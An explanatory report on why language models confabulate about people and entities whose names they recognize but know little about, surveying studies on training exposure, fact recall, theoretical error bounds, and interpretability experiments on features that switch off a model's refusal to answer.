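# Confabulation about names a language model recognizes but knows little about

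## Recognizing a name without knowing the facts

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer many questions about people, books and organizations without looking anything up. Some of their answers are fluent, specific and false. Many papers call these hallucinations. Confabulation is a narrower term, meaning a false answer that a model states as fact. Researchers suspect that models have particular trouble with entities (specific people, places, works or organizations that have names) when they have seen the name often enough to treat it as known but have learned little about the entity itself.

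### Forty author lists

Suppose a particle physicist has worked on large projects for fifteen years and is listed on forty papers, each with several dozen other authors. She has no home page, and no newspaper has profiled her. If a language model is trained on those papers, its training data contains plenty of evidence that her name exists and that it appears near words like "detector" and "collision" and the names of certain colleagues. The data contains nothing about where she studied, who employs her, or which of the papers she led.

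A conference organizer asks a chat assistant, with web search switched off, for a short biography of a little-known physicist. The assistant may reply that it has no reliable information about her. Or it may reply that she is an experimental physicist who took her doctorate at a well-known university in 2009, joined a national laboratory and is best known for a paper on detector calibration, and give the paper's title and journal. The assistant is right that she is a physicist, but the other details are just what a physicist's biography usually contains, and the organizer can't tell from the wording which parts the assistant knows. The same assistant might well have declined if the organizer had asked about a made-up name.

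Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models one open question about each of 4,685 entities. They gave the entity's name and a short description of its role and field, and told the models to answer "unknown" if they did not recognize it. A separate model judged the answers and gave credit only for a specific true fact that was not already in the question. An entity's score is the share of the 36 models that earned credit. Ordinary working researchers averaged 0.40. Engineers named only in the long contributor list of the report on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese company's language model, averaged 0.10, and those in the equivalent list for OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 0.09, or three to four models out of 36. Fictional people scored 0.02 or less.

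So a person's place on a famous roster gives a model almost nothing to state about them. The score doesn't show whether the other thirty-odd models made something up, because the judge gave zero to admissions of ignorance and vague replies as well as to fluent biographies of the wrong person.

### How a name gets into a model

Developers make a chat assistant in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to get better at predicting the next piece of text. It learns facts as a side effect, because a model that has to complete many sentences about France does better if its weights somehow hold the fact that Paris is the capital. The trained model has no list of facts to consult and no catalogue of the documents it was trained on. Pretraining also never rewards leaving a blank,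 so a plausible guess always scores better than no guess.

Later training turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Models also learn at this stage to say that they do not know. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) notes that the developers of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, deliberately included examples that encourage declining. Declining is therefore added to a model that already tends to complete the sentence.

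How much a model can learn about an entity depends on exposure, meaning how often the entity appeared in the training text and in what kinds of text. The kind of text matters as much as the number of mentions. A model can learn dates, degrees and employers from an obituary that repeats a name forty times, but only a field and some colleagues from forty author lists.

Exposure to a name can lead to recognition or recall. Recognition means the model internally treats the name as one it has encountered before, whatever facts it holds. Recall means the model produces a specific, correct fact about the entity from its own weights. The model recognizes the physicist's name but recalls almost nothing about the physicist. Li and Shi use "recognition" for what this report calls recall, since their judge required a fact.

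Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested recognition and factual knowledge separately. They showed three commercial models the names of 995 of the most-viewed people on English Wikipedia, one at a time and without context. They asked whether the model recognized a specific real person and, if so, asked for that person's occupation, age bracket and country. Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed to recognize 93% of the names, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna about 99%. Among the names they recognized, the models got the occupation right 91 to 93% of the time and the country about 87%. Some of the country errors come from the marking, since famous people often live outside their country of citizenship. Still, even for people this famous, the models claimed to recognize slightly more names than they could describe correctly.

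Wang and Song also tested the models on made-up names. Although the prompt told the models not to guess, Sonnet 5.5 claimed to recognize a specific person from 5% of the names, Luna from 15% and Gemini 3.8 Flash from 20%. Some of these claims may be true, because the researchers screened out only names shared with fairly prominent people, and a few of the remaining names probably belong to somebody real. But all three models saw the same names, so the rate of false recognition differs a great deal between models.

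### What can come back

A model asked a question about an entity, such as "Where did she take her doctorate?", can respond in four ways. It can give a correct answer, give a false one, hedge by replying without committing to anything definite ("she probably trained somewhere in Europe"), or decline by saying that it does not know, which papers call abstention or refusal. A specific wrong guess preceded by "probably" could count as either a hedge or a false answer. Evaluators have to choose a rule beforehand, because a model that qualifies every answer will score much better if such guesses count as hedges. The rate of false answers also depends on whether declined questions stay in the total, which is covered with the formulas for comparing groups.

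A biography makes a dozen claims at once, so a single reply can hold several outcomes, and the sensible unit is then the claim.

When a language model gives false answers about people it knows little about, the errors tend to take a few common forms. The model can invent a citation, giving the title and year of a paper that the researcher did not write and that may not exist. It can get a person's biography wrong, listing degrees, employers or dates that are not hers. It can also confuse two people with the same or similar names and attribute facts about one to the other.

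Wang and Song's data suggest that models are more likely to merge two people's identities when the names match exactly than when they are only similar. When a famous name was altered by one letter, the models connected it with the famous person in 66 to 95% of cases, but partly because the prompt included a field for flagging such resemblances. In a second task, the models read a short text about an ordinary person and had to label only what the text supported. When that person had a celebrity's exact name and the text did not mention work, one model, Luna, filled in the celebrity's occupation 17% of the time. When the name differed by one letter, Luna used the celebrity's details in about 1% of cases. The other two models made neither error.

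### Where a false answer comes from

The same false sentence can have three different histories.

An entity may never have appeared in the model's training data. The model can then base its answer only on the wording of the question and whatever the name suggests, such as a likely language or gender.

A language model may be only partly familiar with an entity, as with the physicist. It recognizes the name but has learned few or no specific facts about the entity, and the little it has learned, such as a field or some related names, makes the details it invents more convincing.

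The model may also hold the fact but fail to retrieve it, which is common in current models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For each fact, they gave a model the original passage, cut off just before the key name or date, and counted the fact as stored if the model usually supplied the missing piece. They then asked about the fact in four ways, two of them in the reverse direction. For instance, a model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first show but not which band played its first show at that club. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it usually got all four questions right. The strongest models, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34% of them directly. Thinking, which lets a model work through intermediate text before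 it answers, reduced the failures to 11 or 12%.

Requiring all four questions is a strict standard, and a looser one would shrink the gap. The strict standard is a weaker explanation for why recall differs between popular and unpopular pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Among stored facts, it could directly recall 84.6% for the popular pages but only 63.3% for the unpopular ones, so facts about lesser-known entities are often stored but hard to recall.

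These pages differ from forty author lists, since even a neglected Wikipedia article states facts about its subject outright. Still, the result means that a wrong answer about a recognized name is weak evidence that the model never learned the fact. Anyone estimating what share of fluent false answers comes from partial familiarity, and what share from total ignorance, has to exclude retrieval failures first. Otherwise they will be counted as partial familiarity, because in both cases the model treats the name as known and then gives a wrong answer.

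### Two expectations about obscure names

On one view, errors simply become more common as a model's exposure to a name falls. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark built on nonexistent concepts, treats it as well established that models are more likely to fabricate something about a concept the rarer it is in the pretraining data. It also reports that models behave much the same on nonexistent concepts as on rare ones. If that holds for people's names too, made-up names are just the extreme case of rare names, and half-known names deserve no special attention.

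The rival view is that errors peak for names of intermediate familiarity. A model knows enough about famous entities to answer correctly, and it declines when it has never seen the name. Names in between are familiar enough to trigger an answer, but the model knows too little about them to get it right. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism that would produce this pattern. In experiments on the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, declining was the default, and recognizing a name could switch it off.

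Both views predict few errors about famous people, so low error rates there can't show which view is right. On questions about scientists, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found lower error rates in all eight model settings when at least one of the candidates ranked in the top 1% by fame; in one setting the rate fell from 10.87% to 5.11%. The views disagree about what happens when exposure drops from a little to none.

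*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) grouped questions put to LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, by the Wikipedia traffic of their subjects. The model answered 95% of questions wrong in the least popular of three groups and 48% in the most popular. These results fit a steady rise in errors as subjects become more obscure, but they could not have shown a dip among the most obscure subjects, because the model never declined to answer. In each group, correct answers and two kinds of error add up to 100%. Errors built on associations the model had learned about the subject grew from 1% of answers in the least popular group to 14% in the most popular, while errors without such a basis fell from 94% to 34%. Familiarity seems to increase one kind of error even while it reduces errors overall.

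Ferrando and colleagues did study declining to answer, but they excluded entities between known and unknown. They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. This was reasonable for finding a clean contrast inside the model, but a name the model had seen without learning any facts about it would have been classed as unknown, along with names it had never seen.

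The pattern of errors can depend heavily on whether a model declines to answer. In a hypothetical test, a chat model gets 100 questions about people absent from its training data, 100 about people it half knows and 100 about famous people. It declines 90, 40 and none of them, respectively, and gets 10, 45 and 5 wrong, so errors peak in the middle group. If it could not decline, it might get 99, 80 and 5 wrong. The peak would disappear even though the weights hold the same facts. Both views could therefore be right, each about a different model or way of asking.

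Even if the rate of false answers peaks for half-known people, they may not account for most false answers, because that also depends on how often users ask about them. In these figures, half-known people account for 45 of the 60 false answers when each group gets the same number of questions. If users asked five times as often about people unknown to the model, those questions would produce 50 false answers, while questions about half-known people would still produce 45.

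### The order of work

To find out which picture fits a particular model, an investigator first has to measure how familiar the model is with each entity, so that entities can be grouped for comparison. The rate at which the model makes things up about invented names, which it has never seen, is its baseline for total ignorance. Wang and Song's range of 5 to 20% suggests that this baseline has to be measured separately for each model. Comparing moderately familiar names with unseen ones then shows whether there is a peak, and sorting the wrong answers by cause keeps retrieval failures out of the count. Citations and biographies need separate checks because reference lists and prose go wrong in different ways.

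The choice of remedy comes last because it depends on the cause. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, models built for thinking used it to recover 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. For facts they had not stored, thinking produced a right answer in only 5 to 20% of cases. Longer thinking may therefore recover a date that a model has stored but cannot recall directly, but it will not find the physicist's doctorate, which was never in the forty papers.

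## Why a name becomes familiar before its facts are learned

During pretraining, each of the physicist's forty author lists trains a model to predict her surname after her first name, and to expect the names of certain colleagues nearby. None of the lists trains it to complete "She took her doctorate at", because that sentence never occurs in them. If a single conference page names her university, the model has seen her name forty-one times and that fact once.

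For most people who appear in text, the name tends to appear at least as often as any one fact about them, and often much more, because a sentence that states a fact about someone usually names them too. The name is probably also easier to learn. A model can treat a name as familiar once it has learned little more than the spelling and roughly what kind of text it appears in, but to recall the person's university, it has to connect the name and the question to one answer among hundreds.

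In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. Kalai is a machine learning researcher and the paper's first author. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a title and a year, all of them wrong, but all three titles were about machine learning or algorithms, which fits his field. One answer from each model is only an anecdote, but it is what we would expect from a model that has learned a person's name and field and little else.

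### Accuracy follows exposure

Two preprints from late 2022, both published at conferences in 2023, measured the link between exposure and recall. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used software that identifies entities to search the training text of several open models. For each of a set of trivia and search questions, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a document counted if it mentioned Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of the trivia questions correctly when about ten documents matched and more than 55% when about ten thousand did.

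A matching document doesn't always state the fact. The researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Ten matching documents may therefore include three or four that state the fact.

Rare questions might simply be harder, so the researchers ran two checks. First, people who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. For a more direct check, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, picked 100 trivia questions at each level of exposure, deleted every document that matched them (about 30% of the training text) and retrained the model. The retrained model did much worse on questions that had originally had many matching documents. On questions with few, the two models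 hardly differed, because both did badly.

Over all the questions, the number of documents that mention the subject also predicts accuracy. That relationship disappears among questions whose subject and answer appear together in fewer than five documents, so more mentions of a name did not make a rarely stated fact easier to recall. The study doesn't directly test the physicist's more extreme case, because the researchers dropped questions with no matching documents, assuming the software had made a mistake.

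Counting documents requires access to the training text, which most companies keep private. Kandpal and colleagues found that counts for the same questions agreed closely across five public collections, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, so a public collection can give a rough estimate for a private one. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, instead used the monthly Wikipedia pageviews of a question's subject, which are easier to obtain. They tested ten models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions they built from the public database Wikidata, covering 16 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters got 15% and 16% right, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 got 19%. Nearly all the improvement from size was on questions about popular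 subjects.

Even those low scores include some correct guesses. Accuracy on questions about a subject's country was high and had no clear relationship to popularity, probably because a name often suggests the country. On questions with few possible answers, models tended to fall back on the most common one, such as red for a colour. A model can therefore get an obscure person's nationality right without having learned anything about them. This is a reason to test familiarity using facts that a name doesn't suggest.

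The two studies disagreed about how model size affects accuracy on rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily with size, but so slowly that matching people would take more than a quintillion parameters (their introduction gives a quadrillion). That forecast now looks too pessimistic, at least for facts with a Wikipedia page. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest recent models had stored nearly all such facts, and that popularity mostly affected whether the models could recall them. The older accuracy figures don't distinguish facts a model never learned from facts it couldn't retrieve. They also come from models prompted to answer every question, so they can't show whether false answers are most common at middling popularity.

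### Biographies of invented people

Nobody controls how often real names and facts occur together in web text, so Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch on made-up people. They generated 64,000 people by default, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and current city. They chose the values at random, so a model could not infer one from another. Each biography consisted of six sentences, such as "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai", in shuffled order. The researchers wrote 25 sentence patterns for each attribute and held back five for each person, so a model could pass the test only if it had learned the fact separately from the sentences it was trained on.

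The models learned in three phases. First, they very quickly learned which cities and universities exist. A model at this stage performs as well as is possible using only the statistics of the whole population, with no knowledge of individuals. With 200 equally likely universities, it gives each a probability of about 0.5%. Performance then stopped improving for a long time, and this plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. The models began to connect individual names with their attributes only after the plateau.

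During the plateau, the models were learning which earlier words to draw on. When a language model predicts a word, a mechanism called attention determines how much it draws on each earlier word, and to recall someone's university it has to draw on the person's name. Zucchet and colleagues recorded the attention patterns of a trained model and imposed them on a new one from the start, and the plateau disappeared. The models learned to combine the parts of a full name much sooner, within the first few hundred of 16,000 training steps. This fits the idea that models learn names before facts, but the researchers caution that the early learning of names may be specific to their data, where combining the name also helped predict which sentence would come next.

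Repeating a sentence is not enough to teach a model the fact in it. The models also needed to see the sentences in varying order and with some variety in the wording. In another run with 128,000 people, 8,000 "celebrities" appeared eight times as often as everyone else. The model learned the celebrities' attributes but got only about half of the other people's right. With the study's default settings, each celebrity would have had roughly 90 biographies and each ordinary person 11. Every biography repeated the name in all six sentences, so the model had seen an ordinary person's name more than 60 times and each fact about 11 times. Further training on the ordinary people raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%. These models had 44 million parameters, a tiny fraction of what a chat assistant has, so the exact numbers won't carry over. Zucchet and colleagues also summarize a 2024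 study by Chang and others of a much larger model, in which each encounter with a fact made it slightly more probable and the gain gradually faded when the encounters stopped. A single mention of the physicist's university might leave little trace by the end of training.

The researchers also tested the models on 16,000 people who were absent from the training data. During the plateau, the models spread probability across the possible answers for these people, just as they did for everyone else. Soon after the plateau ended, their predictions about the unseen people became worse than those of a model that knew only the population's statistics. Such a model might give each of 200 universities a 0.5% chance. It would nearly always be wrong, but without being confident in any answer. The trained models instead put too much probability on particular wrong values. These confident errors appeared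 at about the same time as correct recall of people in the training data. One explanation is that a mechanism for looking up names returns something even for a name it has never stored.

The models were less confident about strangers than about people in their training data, so confidence could in principle distinguish the two. But the experiment didn't test partial familiarity of the physicist's kind, because every sentence that contained a name also stated a fact. The strangers' names weren't wholly new either, since the researchers assembled all names from the same lists of first, middle and last names. The models also hadn't been trained to decline to answer. The experiment does show that a model can become confidently wrong about people who weren't in its training data, so we can't assume that partial familiarity explains every fluent error.

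### Facts seen once

Some errors after pretraining follow from the statistics of the training data. Kalai and Vempala proved a lower limit on these errors in 2024, and Kalai and colleagues extended it to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". The limit depends on the singleton rate. Each training example pairs a question with a reply, such as a person's name with a birthday. A singleton is a question that appears exactly once with a reply other than "I don't know", and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples.

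Suppose a tiny training set contains ten birthday statements. Four are about Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and three are about private individuals whose obituaries each appeared once. Those three individuals are singletons, so the singleton rate is 3/10, or 30%. The formula divides by the number of statements, not the number of people, which would give 3/5, or 60%.

If we remove one of the ten statements at random, there is a three in ten chance that the other nine don't mention that person, and a model trained on them would have no basis for the birthday. Alan Turing used this kind of reasoning to estimate how much a sample has missed. Here it suggests that about 30% of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. If the model gives a date for one of them, it will be right about once in 365 attempts. A model that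 memorized all ten statements perfectly would still have this problem. The bound uses facts seen once to estimate the number of facts never seen, though it is easy to misread as a claim that models forget facts seen once.

In full, the theorem puts the error rate, with at least 99% probability, at no less than

singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for birthdays) and δ measures miscalibration. It compares the probability that the model and the training data assign to the answers the model rates above a certain threshold. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the second term is 0.5 percentage points and the third is 1.5, so a well-calibrated model must get at least 18% wrong. With a million examples, the guarantee drops to 7.7%, and with ten it is empty, because the third term alone exceeds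 15 when an error rate can't exceed 1. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the limit is nearly attainable. In the example with 100 million statements, a calibrated learner exists that makes errors at most 20.1% of the time.

The theorem assumes that facts are arbitrary, with no pattern from which a model could infer them, as with birthdays but not nationalities. It also assumes that later questions resemble the training text in whom they concern, and that the training text has no errors and only one way of writing each fact. The researchers expect more errors if the text contains mistakes or states facts in several ways. For a chat assistant, the assumption least likely to hold is that δ, the calibration error, is small. It tends to be small after pretraining but can grow in later training. A system that answered from a fixed table of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would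 never make an error, which the bound allows because the system would be badly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that survive later training largely to benchmarks that give no credit for declining to answer.

The theorem does not distinguish partial familiarity with a name from total ignorance of it. It can estimate how often a pretrained model will lack the fact it needs, but it concerns questions, and "When is the physicist's birthday?" is an unseen question whether her name appeared in forty author lists or nowhere in the training data.

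### Famous athletes in small models

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured recognition and recall on the same names in four Polish-language models, versions of Bielik with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. Each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians) had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure names, and 42 invented names that sounded Polish. The prompt, in Polish, asked who or what the name was and requested a one-sentence answer.

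Brzezinka looked for signs of familiarity in each model's internal activity after it had read the question but before it began to answer. Brzezinka expected that retrieving something stored would concentrate activity in relatively few units, so the study used two measures of concentration. One of them, the inverse participation ratio, squares each unit's share of the total squared activity and adds up the results. The ratio is 1/4 if four units share the activity equally and 1/1,000 if a thousand do.

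For athletes, the better of the two measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.946 in the smallest model and between 0.957 and 0.984 in the others. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.) A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the models' activations, reached at least 0.99. Picking a model's best layer after seeing the results inflates such scores. To check for this, Brzezinka repeated the selection thousands of times with shuffled labels, and 95% of those runs scored below about 0.71. The signal also worked for cities, writers and musicians, and it separated famous from obscure real athletes with an AUROC of 0.97 or above, so it can't just reflect the odd spelling of invented names.

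The models distinguished obscure athletes from invented ones much less well, with scores of 0.70 to 0.82. Brzezinka treats that range as an upper limit on how much the wording of the invented names contributed, and allows that some of it may reflect partial familiarity with the real names. Either way, the obscure names were mostly close to unknown to the models, which gives some support to *PhantomBench*'s proposal to use invented names as stand-ins for rare ones.

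The familiarity signal was already near its maximum in the smallest model, whereas recall started low and rose steeply with size. Each model gave five answers about every athlete, and another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the answers about the famous ones. As the models grew from 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, all five answers were correct for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes. A typical failure identified the right person but added a false achievement, such as a world championship title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski, who has never won one. The physicist is half-known because little was written about her, but a small model can also half-know a national celebrity like Lewandowski, about whom a great deal has been written. The same name may therefore be well known to one model and only partly familiar to another.

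The count of fully correct athletes is somewhat harsh. The study stopped every answer at 64 tokens (word fragments), and the judge could mark a truncated answer wrong. Any verdict the software couldn't parse also counted as an error. A more lenient rubric, which tolerated omissions and cut-off sentences but not invented major achievements, gave counts of 6, 16, 24 and 33. The increase with model size is large under both rubrics. Both rely on the same judge, and a manual check of 615 lenient verdicts found two questionable ones. The 7-billion-parameter model is a compressed version of a larger one, and the study is a preprint by a single author, who tested correctness only on athletes.

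The familiarity signal poorly predicted which famous athletes a model would describe correctly. The trained probe reached 0.93 in the largest model, but that comparison had only nine athletes with errors, and results in the other models were inconsistent. Checking whether a model's five answers agreed in meaning identified wrong answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. That test was probably easier, because it covered all 126 athletes, including the invented ones.

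Of the 2,520 answers about athletes, 1,680 were about obscure or invented people. The four models declined twice and hedged once, and both refusals came from the largest model. Asking for a one-sentence answer probably discouraged declining but didn't prevent it. Given the same prompts, the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 declined all five times for 24 of the invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. A smaller Gemma 4 model did not decline consistently for any athlete. Brzezinka concludes that Bielik fails to decline because of how its developers trained it, since the model's activations already distinguish famous names from the rest.

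The Gemma counts are less certain than the Bielik ones because Brzezinka searched the answers for stock phrases, and an earlier phrase search on Bielik had missed both of the real refusals and flagged a song title as one. Taken at face value, the Gemma counts are no evidence that the model is more likely to answer when a name is real but obscure than when it is invented. With 42 names in each group, a difference of four could easily be chance, and some of the invented names closely resemble those of famous athletes.

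## How a recognized name switches off the refusal to answer

Brzezinka's Polish models recognized famous names internally but almost never declined to answer questions about other names. Errors can peak at intermediate familiarity only if a model is less likely to decline when a name seems familiar. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents Anthropic's experimental evidence for this link in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Other researchers have looked for the link in open models, with mixed results.

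### Features and steering

For each word it reads, a language model holds its intermediate results as a list of numbers, 3,840 of them in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Each layer reads and adds to these numbers, and the model uses the final version of the list to choose the next word. Some patterns across many of the numbers correspond to something a person would recognize, though a single number rarely does. Researchers call such a pattern a feature. Geometrically, it is a direction in the space of all possible lists.

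To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each list of activations as the sum of a few patterns from a catalogue of many thousands. They then read the texts in which a pattern is strongest and give it a label, such as "Michael Jordan" or "unknown name". The label is an interpretation of those examples and may be too narrow or wrong.

Steering means changing the strength of a feature while the model runs. Suppose the model's list of activations had only two numbers, (3, 1), and the feature was the direction (0.6, 0.8). The feature's strength is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If a researcher adds five units of the direction, the list becomes (6, 5), the strength becomes 7.6, and the model continues from the altered list. If the model's answer changes, the feature can affect the answer. It is harder to establish whether the feature normally does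 so, particularly if a strength of 7.6 never occurs in ordinary use.

### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

Lindsey and colleagues built an approximate copy of Haiku from 30 million features. For a given question, they used the copy to graph which features strengthened or weakened others as the model produced the first word of its reply. Because the copy is inexact and uses the model's attention patterns without explaining them, each graph is only a hypothesis. The researchers tested it by changing the features in the real model and checking whether the reply changed as the graph predicted.

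The main example contrasts the basketball player Michael Jordan with "Michael Batkin", a name unknown to the model. Haiku completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with pickleball when the prompt had no chat formatting. When asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologized and replied that it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure by that name.

Two groups of features had opposing effects on the first word of the apology. One group, related to sports, made Haiku more likely to name a sport. The other made an apology more likely and had the larger effect. The researchers labelled it "can't answer" because it is active when an assistant questions the premise of a request or lacks the information to respond.

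The "can't answer" features got direct input from features that are active in almost any chat, so Haiku seems to start with a tendency to decline any question. "Unknown name" features strengthened this tendency. They responded to the pieces of Batkin's name and to a general feature for first names, which suggests that they too are active by default whenever a name appears.

Michael Jordan's name activated features specific to him, which activated "known entity" and "known answer" features. Those weakened or turned off every "can't answer" feature that had been active for Batkin, and Haiku answered "Basketball".

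When the researchers strengthened the "known entity" and "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, Haiku named a sport, apparently at random (one of its answers was chess). When they suppressed the "known answer" features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline to name Jordan's sport. The successful tests needed changes that were large compared with the features' original strengths, which the researchers take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism.

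### A paper Andrej Karpathy did not write

The same researchers also examined an error that Haiku made without steering. They asked it to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. They then asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of their co-authors. Haiku apologized and said that Batson might be a researcher but that it had no reliable information about a specific paper.

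For Batson, the "can't answer" features were active, with input from the chat format and two features that seem to represent unknown names. None of the "known answer" features was active. When the researchers activated them artificially, the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features weakened and Haiku made up a paper. Stronger activation increased the effect.

For Karpathy, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan example were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they reduced the activity of the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. When the researchers substantially suppressed the "known answer" and "known entity" features, the other two groups became stronger, and eventually Haiku declined to answer.

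Some invented scores show how this can go wrong. Suppose the chat format gives declining 10 points, an unfamiliar name adds 4, and the question gives 6 points to naming some paper. For Batson, declining wins by 14 to 6. If Karpathy's name doesn't add the 4 points and his weakly active "known" features subtract 7, declining loses by 3 to 6. None of these scores depends on whether the model has stored the title of any paper by Karpathy. The label of the "known answer" features suggests they might have provided that check, but several were active for Karpathy even though the answer was wrong.

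Batson has published papers too, so Haiku had probably seen his name in training, but it treated the name as unfamiliar and declined to answer. Apparently a name has to be more familiar than that to switch off the refusal. The two examples don't show how much more familiar, so we can't tell from them whether Haiku would decline a question about the physicist who appears in forty author lists.

Karpathy also may not be a case of partial familiarity. He has written widely cited papers, and Haiku may have stored the title of one without retrieving it. Calderon and colleagues found many such failures in other models. The experiment explains why Haiku didn't decline, but it doesn't show whether Haiku lacked the right answer or failed to retrieve it.

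All the evidence comes from a few chosen examples. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose the published cases from these successes. They present the cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, but don't estimate how often the mechanisms operate. Haiku is also two years old, and the experiments don't show whether Anthropic's current models still work this way.

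### Known and unknown entities in Gemma 2

Ferrando and colleagues had already tested a similar idea in open models. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, along with a few attributes of each, such as a player's birthplace or a song's album. They then had the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by".

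For each feature in a published catalogue, the researchers computed a separation score, which is the share of known entities on which the feature was active minus the share of unknown ones. A feature active on 80% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75. They kept the features whose lowest score across the four kinds of entity was highest, to exclude features specific to one kind, such as films.

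The best features came from the middle layers. One was active for known entities and another for unknown ones, and both worked for all four kinds of entity. The unknown-entity feature responded to the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers found almost no correlation between either feature and how predictable each word was in a large body of web text, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that the unknown-entity feature just marks improbable words.

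They also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In the smaller Gemma model, the known-entity feature was active for 6% of the songs and the unknown-entity feature for only 53%. In the larger one, the figures were 22% and 55%. So a model's known-entity feature can be active for a song that was almost certainly not in its training data, perhaps because new titles reuse common words and older titles.

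The researchers discarded entities that fell between known and unknown, but some partly known ones stayed in the contrast, because a film counted as known if the model got at least two of six attributes right. The experiment therefore can't show whether the known-entity feature strengthens gradually with familiarity or jumps at some point. It also can't show whether names like the physicist's activate the feature. If many of them did, they would be among the entities labelled unknown that activate it, along with any that the researchers mislabelled.

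For the steering experiments, the researchers switched to the chat version of Gemma 2, whose developers had trained it to decline some questions. They asked 100 questions about unknown entities of each kind. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the smaller model declined almost every time, and it also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature slightly lowered the refusal rate. In one case, it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player the model had otherwise declined to describe.

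They also edited the model's weights so that no part of it could write the unknown-entity direction into its activations, and it then declined to answer much less often. The features came from a catalogue trained on the version of Gemma that had not yet had chat training. The model therefore seems to learn to recognize entities during pretraining, and chat training then connects that recognition to whether it declines.

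The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model decline more often, but strengthening the known-entity feature did not make it decline less often. The second result matters more for confabulation, because the theory is that a familiar name makes a model answer when it should decline.

The unknown-entity feature may also make facts harder to retrieve. When Gemma 2 completes a sentence about a film, it combines the words of the title at the title's last token. Attention heads (components that move information from one position in the text to another) then carry the film's attributes to the end of the sentence, where the model writes the answer. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of these heads carried "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. The heads paid more attention to known names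 than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature on a known name reduced this attention, and strengthening the known-entity feature on an unknown name increased it. In the smaller Gemma model, the unknown-entity feature reduced attention significantly more than nine of ten random features did, but in the larger model, the top unknown-entity feature did so for only one of the ten.

If the effect also occurs without steering, a weakly recognized name could keep a model from recalling some facts it has stored. That would help explain why Calderon and colleagues found stored facts harder to recall for unpopular pages, though neither group tested the connection.

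### Steering by degrees

A single strong push shows only that a model's behaviour can change. To make a dose-response curve, an idea from pharmacology, the researcher pushes at a range of strengths in both directions and plots how often the behaviour occurs at each. The curve shows how strong a push is needed to change the behaviour, whether the effect grows steadily, whether it reverses when the push does, and at what strength the model's output becomes incoherent.

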